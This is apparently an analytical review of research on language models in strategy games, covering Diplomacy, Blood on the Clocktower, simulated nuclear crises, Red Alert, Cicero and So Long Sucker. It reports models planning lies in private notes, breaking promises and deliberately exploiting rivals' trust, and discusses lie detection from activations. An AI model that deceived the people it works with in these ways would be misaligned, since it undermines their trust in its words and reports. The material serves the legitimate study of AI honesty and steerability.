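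The models' peace was fragile, and a single exploiter could profit at their expense. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other powers had ten or fewer units left. It then handed control to a program trained on no-press Diplomacy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, which captured weakly defended centers. Once the exploiter held more than ten centers, or two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 and disbanded its own units to collect points. The models kept disarming beside an openly aggressive neighbor and attributing peaceful motives to it. Mukobi and colleagues call the models' play "extremely dovish and credulous".

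High welfare in this game is weak evidence of steerability, because a habitually agreeable model would disarm whether or not it had understood the goal. Play against the exploiter helps show whether a model is following the goal or just being agreeable. The prompt asked each model to maximize its own points, which sometimes requires an army. Models that left their centers undefended next to an attacker were no longer serving that goal, though their play looked as cooperative as before.

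A more informative comparison is with games under the standard rules, where models had nearly the same harness but the usual goal of conquest. They captured centers from one another much more often in those games, so the goal seems to have changed their behavior. Part of the difference is mechanical, however, because powers that have disbanded most of their units have little left to attack with.

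The researchers had first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, which worked much less well than the trained program. Such prompting would be a stronger test of steerability, because the instruction goes against the models' usual behavior. But the result doesn't show whether the models failed to follow the instruction to attack or followed it but attacked badly, and both are plausible for models from 2023.

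### Roles that require lying

In Diplomacy, a player can choose to be honest, but in Blood on the Clocktower some players have to deceive the others. A good team plays against a smaller evil team, and only the evil players know who is on which side. Every day the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Most players have a special power, such as learning a fact about someone else, so an evil player needs a false identity that fits everything the others have discovered.

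For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play this game. The rankings come from 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which means Astra should win about 92% of games between them.

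In one game, an Astra Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power would keep working after death proposed that the Demon accuse him. The good players, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate, and one of them later confirmed that he had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

Opus 5.5 was just as devious when it played evil against Opus 4.6. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the Demon's teammates would inherit his role if he died. She joined the calls for his execution, on the condition that the village execute the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint is a good player whose execution makes the good team lose at once. The Saint agreed to the condition, convinced that the Demon's death would end the game.

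Opus 5.5 evidently had no trouble lying in this game, unlike Opus 4 in the stories from the Diplomacy showcase. Anthropic may have changed its training between the two models. A model may also treat a bluff as honest play when its role requires one and everyone at the table knows that some players are lying. A promise to an ally in Diplomacy is more like an ordinary promise. Having the same model play both games would help distinguish these explanations.

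Each model's overall rating depends on how well it catches liars as well as how well it lies, so Astra's 92% isn't the rate at which it out-lies Opus 4.6. In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a summary of the results, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead came from the good role, where its models were more skeptical of isolated pieces of evidence, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly level when they played evil.

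Other leaderboards report results separately for each role. On Clocktower Radio, which has pairs of models play mirrored games, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost identical ratings of 1747 and 1743. Kimi wins 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo wins 88% and 58%. Kimi has played only 34 matches and MiMo 26, so the gap between their evil win rates could easily be due to chance. *Among us*, which studied another deception game, found that models trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception, so the balance between the two skills probably depends on the game and the models.

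*Among us* also used simple detectors to identify lies from a model's internal activations. The detectors had learned from examples of a model told to pretend to be dishonest, and they recognized lies in the game very reliably. Two internal features also helped to detect deception, but adjusting them didn't make the model lie less. Being able to detect a model's lies therefore doesn't guarantee being able to steer it away from lying.

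Patel's ranking compares models rather than prompts, so it can't show how much a model's lying depends on the advice it receives. A low win rate as evil would also be ambiguous, since a model could lose because it avoided lying or because it lied badly. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has 538 games with the full private reasoning of every player. A reader could use this reasoning to check whether a losing evil player had avoided lying or had planned a lie that failed.

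### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Clocktower requires deceit, but its only violence is part of a parlor game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne rated them from −95 to 1000, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the affected player was told.

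Nine games had no stated deadline, although they stopped after 40 turns at most. The other 12 had one written into the scenario. The wins in the table leave out the games that models played against themselves:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
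| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's results changed the most. Without a deadline it both signaled and showed restraint, and lost, but with one it became a dangerous opponent whose wins included all three games against Claude. These samples are small. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06 for the change in GPT-5.2's win rate and for the change in Claude's, and the two changes are not independent because some of GPT-5.2's wins are Claude's losses.

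The change in GPT-5.2's conduct is clearer. The median of its highest action per game was 175 in games without a deadline, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one (p ≈ 0.003, although two of the six appearances come from a single game against itself). Claude's highest action was usually around 850 with or without a deadline.

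Payne can't attribute all of this to the deadline. The games without a deadline concerned a shift of power between rivals or the credibility of an alliance, while those with one included a regime fighting for survival and a state afraid of a first strike. Those situations might push a model toward force even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. Running the same scenario with and without the sentence that sets the deadline would show how much of the difference it causes.

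Some of the aggression may have been instruction following. The prompt for one scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. In its private reasoning, Claude cited this as an "instruction" and concluded that it had to press its advantage.

The assigned leaders mattered too. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it used unpredictability strategically, but the prompts had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. One remark Payne quotes to illustrate Gemini's approach came from Claude playing that leader, according to the remark's footnote. The models did respond to the description to different degrees. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. If each model played that leader about equally often, these figures may reflect how closely the models followed a persona prompt as much as their own characters.

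Payne's other explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. Payne suspects that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but only up to a threshold, which the prospect of certain defeat could push it past. Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint. It described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training caused the pattern.

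GPT-5.2 may also have interpreted its goal differently. Payne assumes that the leaders want security for their state, with territory and power as stand-ins, but notes that the code doesn't state this. A leader who gives up some territory to avoid a nuclear war could reasonably claim to have protected the state. GPT-5.2's losses without a deadline therefore don't show that it disobeyed an instruction. A deadline that made defeat final may have been its first indication that holding back meant losing.

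In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was honest mainly at low levels of conflict, where its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at the highest levels. Payne thinks Claude was building trust to exploit later. The paper quotes Claude describing one sudden escalation as exploiting a rival's expectation of restraint, so at least some of the deception was deliberate.

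The evidence that GPT-5.2 deceived deliberately is weaker. Payne's main example is its last turn in a game about regime survival, when it destroyed Gemini after long restraint. But GPT-5.2 had signaled an expanded nuclear campaign, rated 725, and chose the same action. The accident rule then escalated that action to all-out war, so the software caused the mismatch between signal and outcome.

In 21 games, none of the three models chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that gave something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules might be enough to explain the lack of concessions. Every game ended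 with a winner, so a player that conceded something moved closer to losing and got nothing in return.

### From games to real diplomacy

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) argued that the findings from the nuclear games can't be extrapolated to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme, often with regimes facing a first strike or annihilation. It added that the developers' top models might have behaved differently.

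Payne concedes part of this, calling the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and noting that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Payne defends the simulations on the grounds that governments are already exploring AI for analysis and planning, and that models can play thousands of games where history offers few cases and experiments on people are expensive. Payne adds the condition that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it doesn't.

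The 21 games can't meet that condition by themselves, because no people played them. Payne compares the models with theories of deterrence and with historical leaders, but such comparisons are loose enough to fit many kinds of behavior. Payne also cites a more direct comparison, a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These results are a reason to worry about models as advisers and to avoid using them as stand-ins for human leaders.

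Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why games are a poor model of diplomacy. The board game Diplomacy has a fixed map, a fixed list of moves and one way to win. Governments pursue several goals at once, and their negotiations can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Simulations rarely account for whether an agreement lasts. They also tend to score only the outcome, although slowly building trust can matter as much.

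Pozniak and Sania also looked for better evidence, but their search of 79,954 research records up to April 2026 found only 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real situations, and the other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Pozniak and Sania screened mostly titles and abstracts and couldn't see classified work. Their named examples also leave out Payne's paper, which came out within the period they covered.

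OpenAI also urged caution when it tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models in environments designed to be difficult, warning against treating the results as directly representative of real-world misbehavior. In the vending-machine contest, the models knew that they were in a simulation, and the researchers considered the runs too few for a confident ranking. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, points out that a person normally knows the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown the same for current models. If a model can't reliably tell the two apart, a lie in a game is some evidence about what it might do outside one.

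Pozniak and Sania recommend testing models on limited tasks from real foreign-policy work, such as spotting signs of escalation or checking whether a party has complied with an agreement. They consider this more feasible than judging a model's dispositions in strategic reasoning, which is the main aim of the Diplomacy showcase and the nuclear games. Each task should have a defined output, and researchers should compare the model's work with that of people working with and without the model.

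Payne's games included something close to such a task, since every model had to predict its opponent's next action. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. This isn't a fair ranking, because the models faced different opponents. Still, an analyst could score the forecasts without deciding whether a model is hawkish or has obeyed its prompt. The worst errors came near deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

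## Direct orders about how to play

A specific order such as "surround the enemy" leaves less to interpret than a persona or a goal, because an observer can see from the map whether the units did it. With a persona or a goal, the model has to decide which moves fit.

### Commands in Red Alert

In *From Winning to Understanding*, Li, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test such orders in Red Alert, a real-time war game. A language model acts as commander for 30 minutes and has to build an economy, scout unknown territory and defeat an opponent.

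In this benchmark, the model issues a limited number of high-level intentions at a low frequency instead of controlling individual units. Deterministic software carries them out, so the same intention in the same situation always leads to the same actions. A failure to follow a command is more likely to come from the model's choice of intentions than in Diplomacy, where a model can choose a move that complies and still fail by writing it in the wrong notation. The interface also limits obedience, since a command can't be carried out if no available intention corresponds to it or if the model has already used up its budget of intentions.

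The benchmark has models play computer opponents with different styles and ranks the models by matches against each other. A separate test measures steerability by giving every model the same human commands, such as "surround the enemy" or an instruction to protect fragile units by keeping them in the back. The software also logs economic growth and spending, combat losses and how much of the map the player can see, so researchers can look for reasons behind a defeat.

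None of the six models in *From Winning to Understanding* was best at everything. The paper describes how one system can follow instructions precisely and still struggle against adaptive opponents, while another manages its economy well but coordinates its army badly. This comparison is qualitative, so it supports scoring obedience and winning separately but doesn't show how much the two rankings differ. The benchmark also has little negotiation, so it doesn't test whether a model keeps following an order when an ally or a rival argues against it.

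A different Red Alert system shows why it helps to have plain software carry out the intentions. In *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent sets the strategy, a second runs production to carry it out, and a third commands the troops. If the troops stay put after a directive to attack, the strategy agent may have written a vague directive or the troop agent may have disregarded a clear one.

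Tian and colleagues gave the commander 16 cards of advice drawn from 80 earlier matches, and its wins rose from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. All the matches used the same map and starting configuration. One card suggests ordering a small defense group, such as three riflemen and three rocket soldiers, while keeping at least 500 in cash. A program could check the match log to see whether the agents kept to both numbers, which the win rate alone doesn't show.

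### Scoring a specific order

Even "surround the enemy" needs a definition before a program can score it. An experimenter might divide the area around the enemy's main force into six equal sectors and count the order as complete if friendly units occupy at least five of them within a minute. Also recording how many sectors were occupied would distinguish a near miss from no attempt.

The table gives possible scoring rules for four instructions, including the invented order about hold moves from the first section:

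| Instruction | What a program could count | What the experimenter must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Surround the enemy | Occupied sectors around the enemy force | How many sectors, and how soon |
| Protect fragile units in the back | Battles in which fragile units stand farther from the enemy than sturdy ones | Which units are fragile |
| Hold with one unit in five | Hold orders as a share of all orders | How many turns to average over |
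| Be aggressive | Attacks, threats, captured territory or risks taken | What the instruction means |

The first three need a few technical choices, which the experimenter can make before the match and apply to every model. For "be aggressive", the choice of measure largely determines the result. A model that sends fierce threats but attacks nobody would pass if the measure were threats and fail if it were attacks. The aggressive Diplomacy prompts of Duffy and colleagues, which set no target for hold orders, have this problem. Based on their Ludo experiments, Jain and Kumar advise developers to use concrete, measurable instructions instead of vague descriptions of behavior.

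A specific order still needs a baseline, because units can end up in the requested formation by accident. Suppose a model keeps its artillery behind its tanks in 40% of battles without a command, and in 85% when told to protect fragile units. The command raises the rate by 45 of a possible 60 percentage points. The remaining 15 points give a miscalibration of 15/60, or 0.25.

The experimenter can also choose an order that the model wouldn't carry out just by playing better, such as surrounding an enemy it could defeat faster from the front. A high compliance score is weak evidence of how well the model plays. Jain and Kumar point out that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku both followed the rules of Ludo almost perfectly but adopted opposite strategies.

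### How Cicero's messages followed a plan

Meta's Cicero is an early example of a language model working under exact orders in full-press Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) combined a separate planning program, which chose the moves, with a fairly small language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which wrote the messages. For each message, the planner gave the language model an "intent", a list of planned moves for Cicero and the recipient.

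To train the language model, the researchers needed to pair human messages with the plans behind them. They had about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, but they couldn't reliably tell the plans from the moves that followed, because players lie and change their minds. So they trained a second model to infer what the two players would do if the conversation stopped at a given message. It learned only from situations where the players seemed to be telling the truth. On a small test set, the inferred plans matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

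An example in the paper shows how the parts fit together. England has proposed a "bounce" in the English Channel, meaning that both powers move there and block each other. France declines because it needs to move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. With Cicero playing England, the reply takes shape as follows:

1. The planner predicts France's move from the board and the conversation, and expects Brest to Mid-Atlantic.
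2. It looks for England's best response to the moves it expects from the other powers, and settles on London to the North Sea.
3. Those two moves become the intent. When several French moves seem likely, the planner uses the one that would be best for England.
4. The language model receives the intent, the board, the recent moves and the conversation, and writes "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
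5. Filters check the message for nonsense, for contradictions with the intent, and for information that would hurt England if France knew it.
6. The planner recalculates after every message sent or received. When the turn ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

Because of the last step, a message can match the plan when Cicero sends it but be false by the end of the turn.

The prediction in step 1 balances self-interest against habit. For each player, the planner looks for the strategy that maximizes

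expected value of the strategy − λ × distance from human-like play

Here "human-like play" is what a model trained on human games predicts after the same conversation. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The planner predicts that France will act much as people usually do after such a promise if λ is large, and that it will do whatever benefits it most if λ is small. Cicero has no separate lie detector during play, so this balance keeps it from assuming that every promise will be kept.

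Bakhtin and colleagues tested the control over messages by having experts label messages from 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Information given to the language model | Message fits the plan | Message fits the board | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither board nor intent | 76.2% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Board, no intent | 83.3% | 84.1% | 29.4% |
| Board and intent | 92.9% | 87.3% | 37.3% |

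Adding the intent reduced messages that didn't fit the plan from 21 to 9. If we treat the two results as separate samples, they would differ this much by chance about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The starting point was high even though the model had never seen the plan, probably because many of its messages were too general to contradict any plan. For example, "How are you thinking of opening?" fits almost every set of moves. In a stricter test, experts would guess the plan from the message alone, which would show how much of the order the message conveyed.

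The paper's example of three intents in one position comes closer to that. When Cicero, playing England, plans to take Belgium itself, it asks France for support. When it plans to help France take Belgium, it offers support. When it plans an aggressive move against Russia into the Barents Sea, it tells Germany about the move but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. So a message can fit the plan but omit what its reader would most want to know.

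Control was imperfect even after filtering. In a test on 1,013 messages, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the bad messages while blocking 24% of all messages. The results also don't carry over directly to chat models, because Cicero's language model learned from millions of examples to turn a list of moves into a message, whereas a chat model in a Diplomacy harness gets its orders in ordinary English, among many other instructions.

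### Whether Cicero won by strategy or by talk

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, and the other players didn't know it was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These scores can't show how much its messages contributed, because a strong planner might have won even with poor messages.

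Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, looked at the two abilities separately. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. The three sent either Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about game actions, or random messages from old games.

The type of message made little difference. The best condition, messages about game actions only, added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gain little from talking to one another, but people may respond to messages in ways that Cicero doesn't.

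Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games with two to four human players each, and Cicero won 20 of them. That figure somewhat overstates Cicero's strength, because copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games. It is fairer to compare results for each power, and Cicero averaged more centers than the humans with all seven. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 centers against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

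To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talks began. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Cicero still won, which fits Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that Cicero relied more on strategy than on talk.

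The persuasion gap may partly reflect distrust of machines. Unlike the league players, these participants knew that a bot was playing, and they became good at identifying it. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Cicero's planner also considered only how a conversation would affect moves in the current turn, so it could not plan messages to build an alliance over several game years.

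None of the games against people included a version of Cicero that sent no messages, which would have been the most direct test of how much its messages helped. Its planner also used incoming messages to predict moves, so some of the benefit of negotiation may have come from reading messages rather than sending them. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, after England accepted a truce, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and began to move its own forces away.

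Cicero's wins are therefore poor evidence of how closely its language model followed the planner's intents.

### Orders that have to last

Cicero's language model received a new intent for every message, so it never had to retain an old one. In STRATA, the software keeps each directive in force until the commander replaces it. Neither design tests whether a language model still follows an order from many turns earlier. *Adaptive Command* (2025) describes a StarCraft II system in which a player agrees on an opening strategy with a language model and then keeps adjusting that strategy during the match. In a setup like that, a later correction could hide that the model had stopped following the original instruction.

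The closest evidence comes from interactive stories. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) has one agent narrate a story while another plays a character in it, and automatically checks whether the narrator keeps to commitments and facts fixed at the start. When the player tried to push the story off course, only 42% of runs with the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, survived 20 turns. At a constant risk of failure, about 4% per turn, only 11% would survive the 50 movement turns of a Diplomacy match to 1925. This estimate is rough because newer models may do better and because Diplomacy, unlike a story, can reward a broken commitment with supply centers.

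A direct test in Diplomacy would be easy to score. The experimenter could tell the model playing Turkey in Spring 1901 never to move a fleet into the Black Sea, then check every later turn in which a Turkish fleet could go there. In some matches the harness would repeat the instruction each turn, and in others the model would have to keep it in its own diary. If the model broke the instruction only when it wasn't repeated, forgetting would be the likely cause. If the model also broke it when it was repeated, the experimenter could check whether the violations followed an offer from Russia or came when the Black Sea was the quickest way to another supply center.

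## What models say compared with what they do

A Diplomacy match leaves a record of every message a model sent, its private notes and its orders. Researchers can compare these to see whether the model kept its word, without running new matches. They would need the same comparison to test whether a model follows an instruction such as "keep every agreement you make".

### How promise tracking works

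The best-documented method comes from *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Duffy and colleagues followed the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as model judges, which are language models that label the messages or moves of other models. The method has five steps:

1. The first judge reads France's messages and looks for commitments. Its prompt covers explicit promises ("I will..."), conditional ones, and looser proposals that begin with "Let's" or "We should".
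2. It sorts each promise into one of four types: defense (non-aggression or protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offense (a joint attack) or support (backing another player's units). It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
3. If there are several possible promises, the researchers keep the one with the highest confidence score.
4. The second judge compares the promise with France's next orders and marks it as kept or broken. An attack on the other player, help for somebody else's attack and a failure to give promised help all count as breaking it.
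5. The share of promises marked as broken is the betrayal rate.

The first step is very inclusive and picks up even proposals such as "We should attack Germany." If the other player declines, France has no reason to attack, but the second judge could still count the missing attack as a broken promise.

### France's offer to Italy

A match in the appendix of the paper's 2025 version, in which Kimi-K2 played France against Italy, shows what the method can miss. In Fall 1906, France told Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. If Italy complied, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany, and then, it said, "we can discuss a DMZ [demilitarized zone] in the Alps". If Italy refused, France would turn all its armies south.

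The first judge would probably record this as a conditional promise of neutrality or defense. The second would then check France's orders for Fall 1906. If the army in Piedmont went to Tuscany, the promise would probably count as kept.

Italy complied. In Spring 1908, France ordered its army in Tuscany to invade Rome. France wrote in its private diary that the army was well placed to threaten Italy and that the move would disrupt Italy's southern holdings.

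Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal of the agreement, but their tracker checks only the orders that immediately follow the talks. It would not connect the 1906 offer with an invasion three turns later, although it would count the invasion if France had repeated its assurances in Spring 1908. The offer also promised little, since France proposed only to discuss a demilitarized zone, and Tuscany borders Rome. The diary entry dates from the invasion, so it doesn't show whether France was already planning to attack when it made the offer.

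Because the window is short, the second judge may also count a promise as broken too early. If France says in the fall that it will support an attack next spring, the judge may look for that support in the fall orders and not find it.

### Which promises the models broke

The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The rates for each type of promise differ much more:

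| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or to support another player. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand strategic trade-offs, so they keep easy promises and break those that would most limit their freedom.

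Passive or clumsy play is a simpler explanation. A player whose unit holds keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. Many models held often, and they had to work out supports for other powers' units by themselves, so they could have produced much the same pattern without calculating anything.

Models are less likely to break a promise of neutrality by mistake than a promise of offense or support, because attacking a player usually requires a legal move order. Kimi-K2 broke neutrality promises almost three times as often as Gemini did, while the two models were much closer on offense and support. The neutrality gap is therefore better evidence than the overall betrayal rate that the two models treat their commitments differently.

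The overall rate also depends on the types of promises a model makes. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's promises but only 25.2% of Gemini's. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises and broken each type as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been about 48%. The mix therefore accounts for only a few points of the gap between the two models.

Models broke more promises to their immediate neighbors than to other players, perhaps partly because they had more opportunities to do so. For example, France can hardly attack Turkey early in the game, so it can easily keep a promise to leave Turkey alone.

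Eight games per model is a small sample, and promises within one game aren't independent. If a model's betrayal rate varied between games with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over eight games would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Kimi-K2's rate varied least between games. Four models are also too few to show whether model size matters, though Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship.

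The rates may not be unusually high by human standards, since people in the Cooperate to Compete games left about a third of their commitments unfulfilled. The researchers didn't repeat the games with a prompt asking the models to keep their promises, so the rates don't measure steerability, though they could serve as the baseline for such a test.

### How reliable the judges are

To check the judges, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at three different settings for randomness. The three sets of labels agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5:

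kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement implies 68% agreement by chance alone. With two labels, that would happen if about 80% of the messages received the same one. Much of the 84% therefore reflects how unevenly the labels were distributed.

This check shows only that GPT-4o is moderately consistent with itself, although Duffy and colleagues say it validates their method. Three runs of the same model can all make the same mistake, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The check also seems to cover only the labeling of messages. Deciding whether an order kept a promise is a different task that requires understanding the map and the notation.

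*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) uses a more demanding check. Three of its authors, serving as human experts, labeled 128 messages by hand for eight tactics, such as apologizing or building rapport. Their agreement with one another was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa that is more reliable when some labels are much more common than others. The model judges agreed moderately with the experts on average, and did better than crowd workers had.

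How well the judges labeled tactics depended heavily on their prompts. Li and colleagues tried three small models as judges, and all three did poorly when simply asked to label the tactics. Adding instructions improved their labels, and adding examples improved them further. A betrayal rate could therefore change when a researcher rewrites the judge's prompt, even if the players' messages and orders stay the same. The judges recognized apologies and compliments easily but had trouble with expressions of personal thoughts.

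### Lies, changes of mind and mistakes

A broken promise is a lie only if the player didn't intend to keep it. The player may have meant it and then received a better offer, or tried to keep it but written an illegal order. The game engine rejected enough of the models' orders for mistakes to explain a noticeable share of the broken promises.

The second judge's prompt isn't designed to tell these cases apart. Its four labels for the context of a betrayal are under pressure, opportunistic, strategic and chaotic, and none of them describes an honest mistake.

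The harness does collect the information needed to separate them, in the summary that each model writes after the talks. A researcher could compare the intentions in that summary with the model's attempted orders:

| Private summary | Attempted order | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to break the promise | Breaks it | Deliberate betrayal |
| Intends to keep the promise | Breaks it with a valid order | Change of mind |
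| Intends to keep the promise | Tries to keep it but gets the notation wrong | Mistake |
| Leaves the promise out | Breaks it | Forgetting, or an intention the model didn't write down |

Even the first row could reflect either a planned lie or a later change of plan. The talks last three rounds, so a model could make a sincere promise in the first round and abandon it after a new offer in the third. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs to know what the model intended before it spoke.

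*When Agents Lie* (2026) records what models say and do by having them write a private plan, make a public announcement and then choose an action in each round of a game. The plan includes both the intended action and the intended announcement. In one example from the prompts, a player plans to announce the cheap option to gain trust and then choose the expensive one.

The experiment covers three frontier models and six games, each lasting ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the actions that broke an announcement were already in the model's private plan. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the share was at least 96% in Diners, where players split a restaurant bill and choose cheap or expensive meals, and in El Farol, where players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Very few of the broken announcements in those two games therefore resulted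 from a change of plan.

However, the prompts may have encouraged planned deception. They require the action and the announcement as separate items, which suggests that the two can differ, and they repeat the model's private plan just before it makes the announcement. Choosing between two meals also leaves little room for the kinds of mistakes common in Diplomacy.

*When Agents Lie* reports that the share of planned deviations isn't a fixed property of a model. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 also suggest that the setting matters. In the nuclear crises without a deadline, the model's actions mostly matched its words.

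### Messages that match a strategy

A model can also break promises often while writing messages that fit its goals almost perfectly. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles and several games, including Diplomacy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled the Diplomacy messages on six measures, such as how often other players accepted a proposal and whether a deal would benefit both sides. People also labeled some of the messages to check Claude's accuracy.

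One of the six measures was whether a model's messages matched its stated negotiation strategy, which they did in over 98% of cases. This is consistent with the betrayal rates of 35% to 51%, because those come from comparing messages with orders.

Suppose France's strategy is to keep Italy calm while it prepares to invade. France promises Italy peace and then attacks. Yao and colleagues would count the message as matching the strategy, and Duffy and colleagues would count the promise as broken, so a model that always lied this way could score 100% on both measures.

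The 98% figure is also a poor measure of how precisely the messages carried out the strategy. If a model's strategy is to "build good relations", almost any friendly message will match. The test of Cicero's messages had the same problem.

OpenAI's o1 was one of the stronger planners in *SPIN-Bench*, but it played Diplomacy worse once it could negotiate. Yao and colleagues suggest that extensive social interaction can make its reasoning less coherent. Its play could also have worsened because negotiation makes the prompt longer, which may cause more orders to fail, or because it lets the other players coordinate against a strong opponent. Adding irrelevant messages of the same length to a game without negotiation would help separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of negotiation.

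o1's messages could fit its strategy even as its moves got worse, so a message alignment score doesn't show whether a model can carry out an instruction on the board.

### Private notes in So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a 1950 game that forces players to end their alliances. Four players place colored chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the chip below. A player who runs out of chips must get some from a rival or leave the game, and the last player left wins.

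In January 2026, an independent project had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B play each other in 146 games. The models could call a tool to write private notes. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 107 cases in which these notes contradicted a public statement. In one case, Gemini wrote that it should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. Publicly, it told Yellow that they should work together and could both win.

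GPT-OSS never used the tool. The write-up concludes that GPT-OSS was "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without concern for the truth, whereas lying requires knowing the truth and misrepresenting it.

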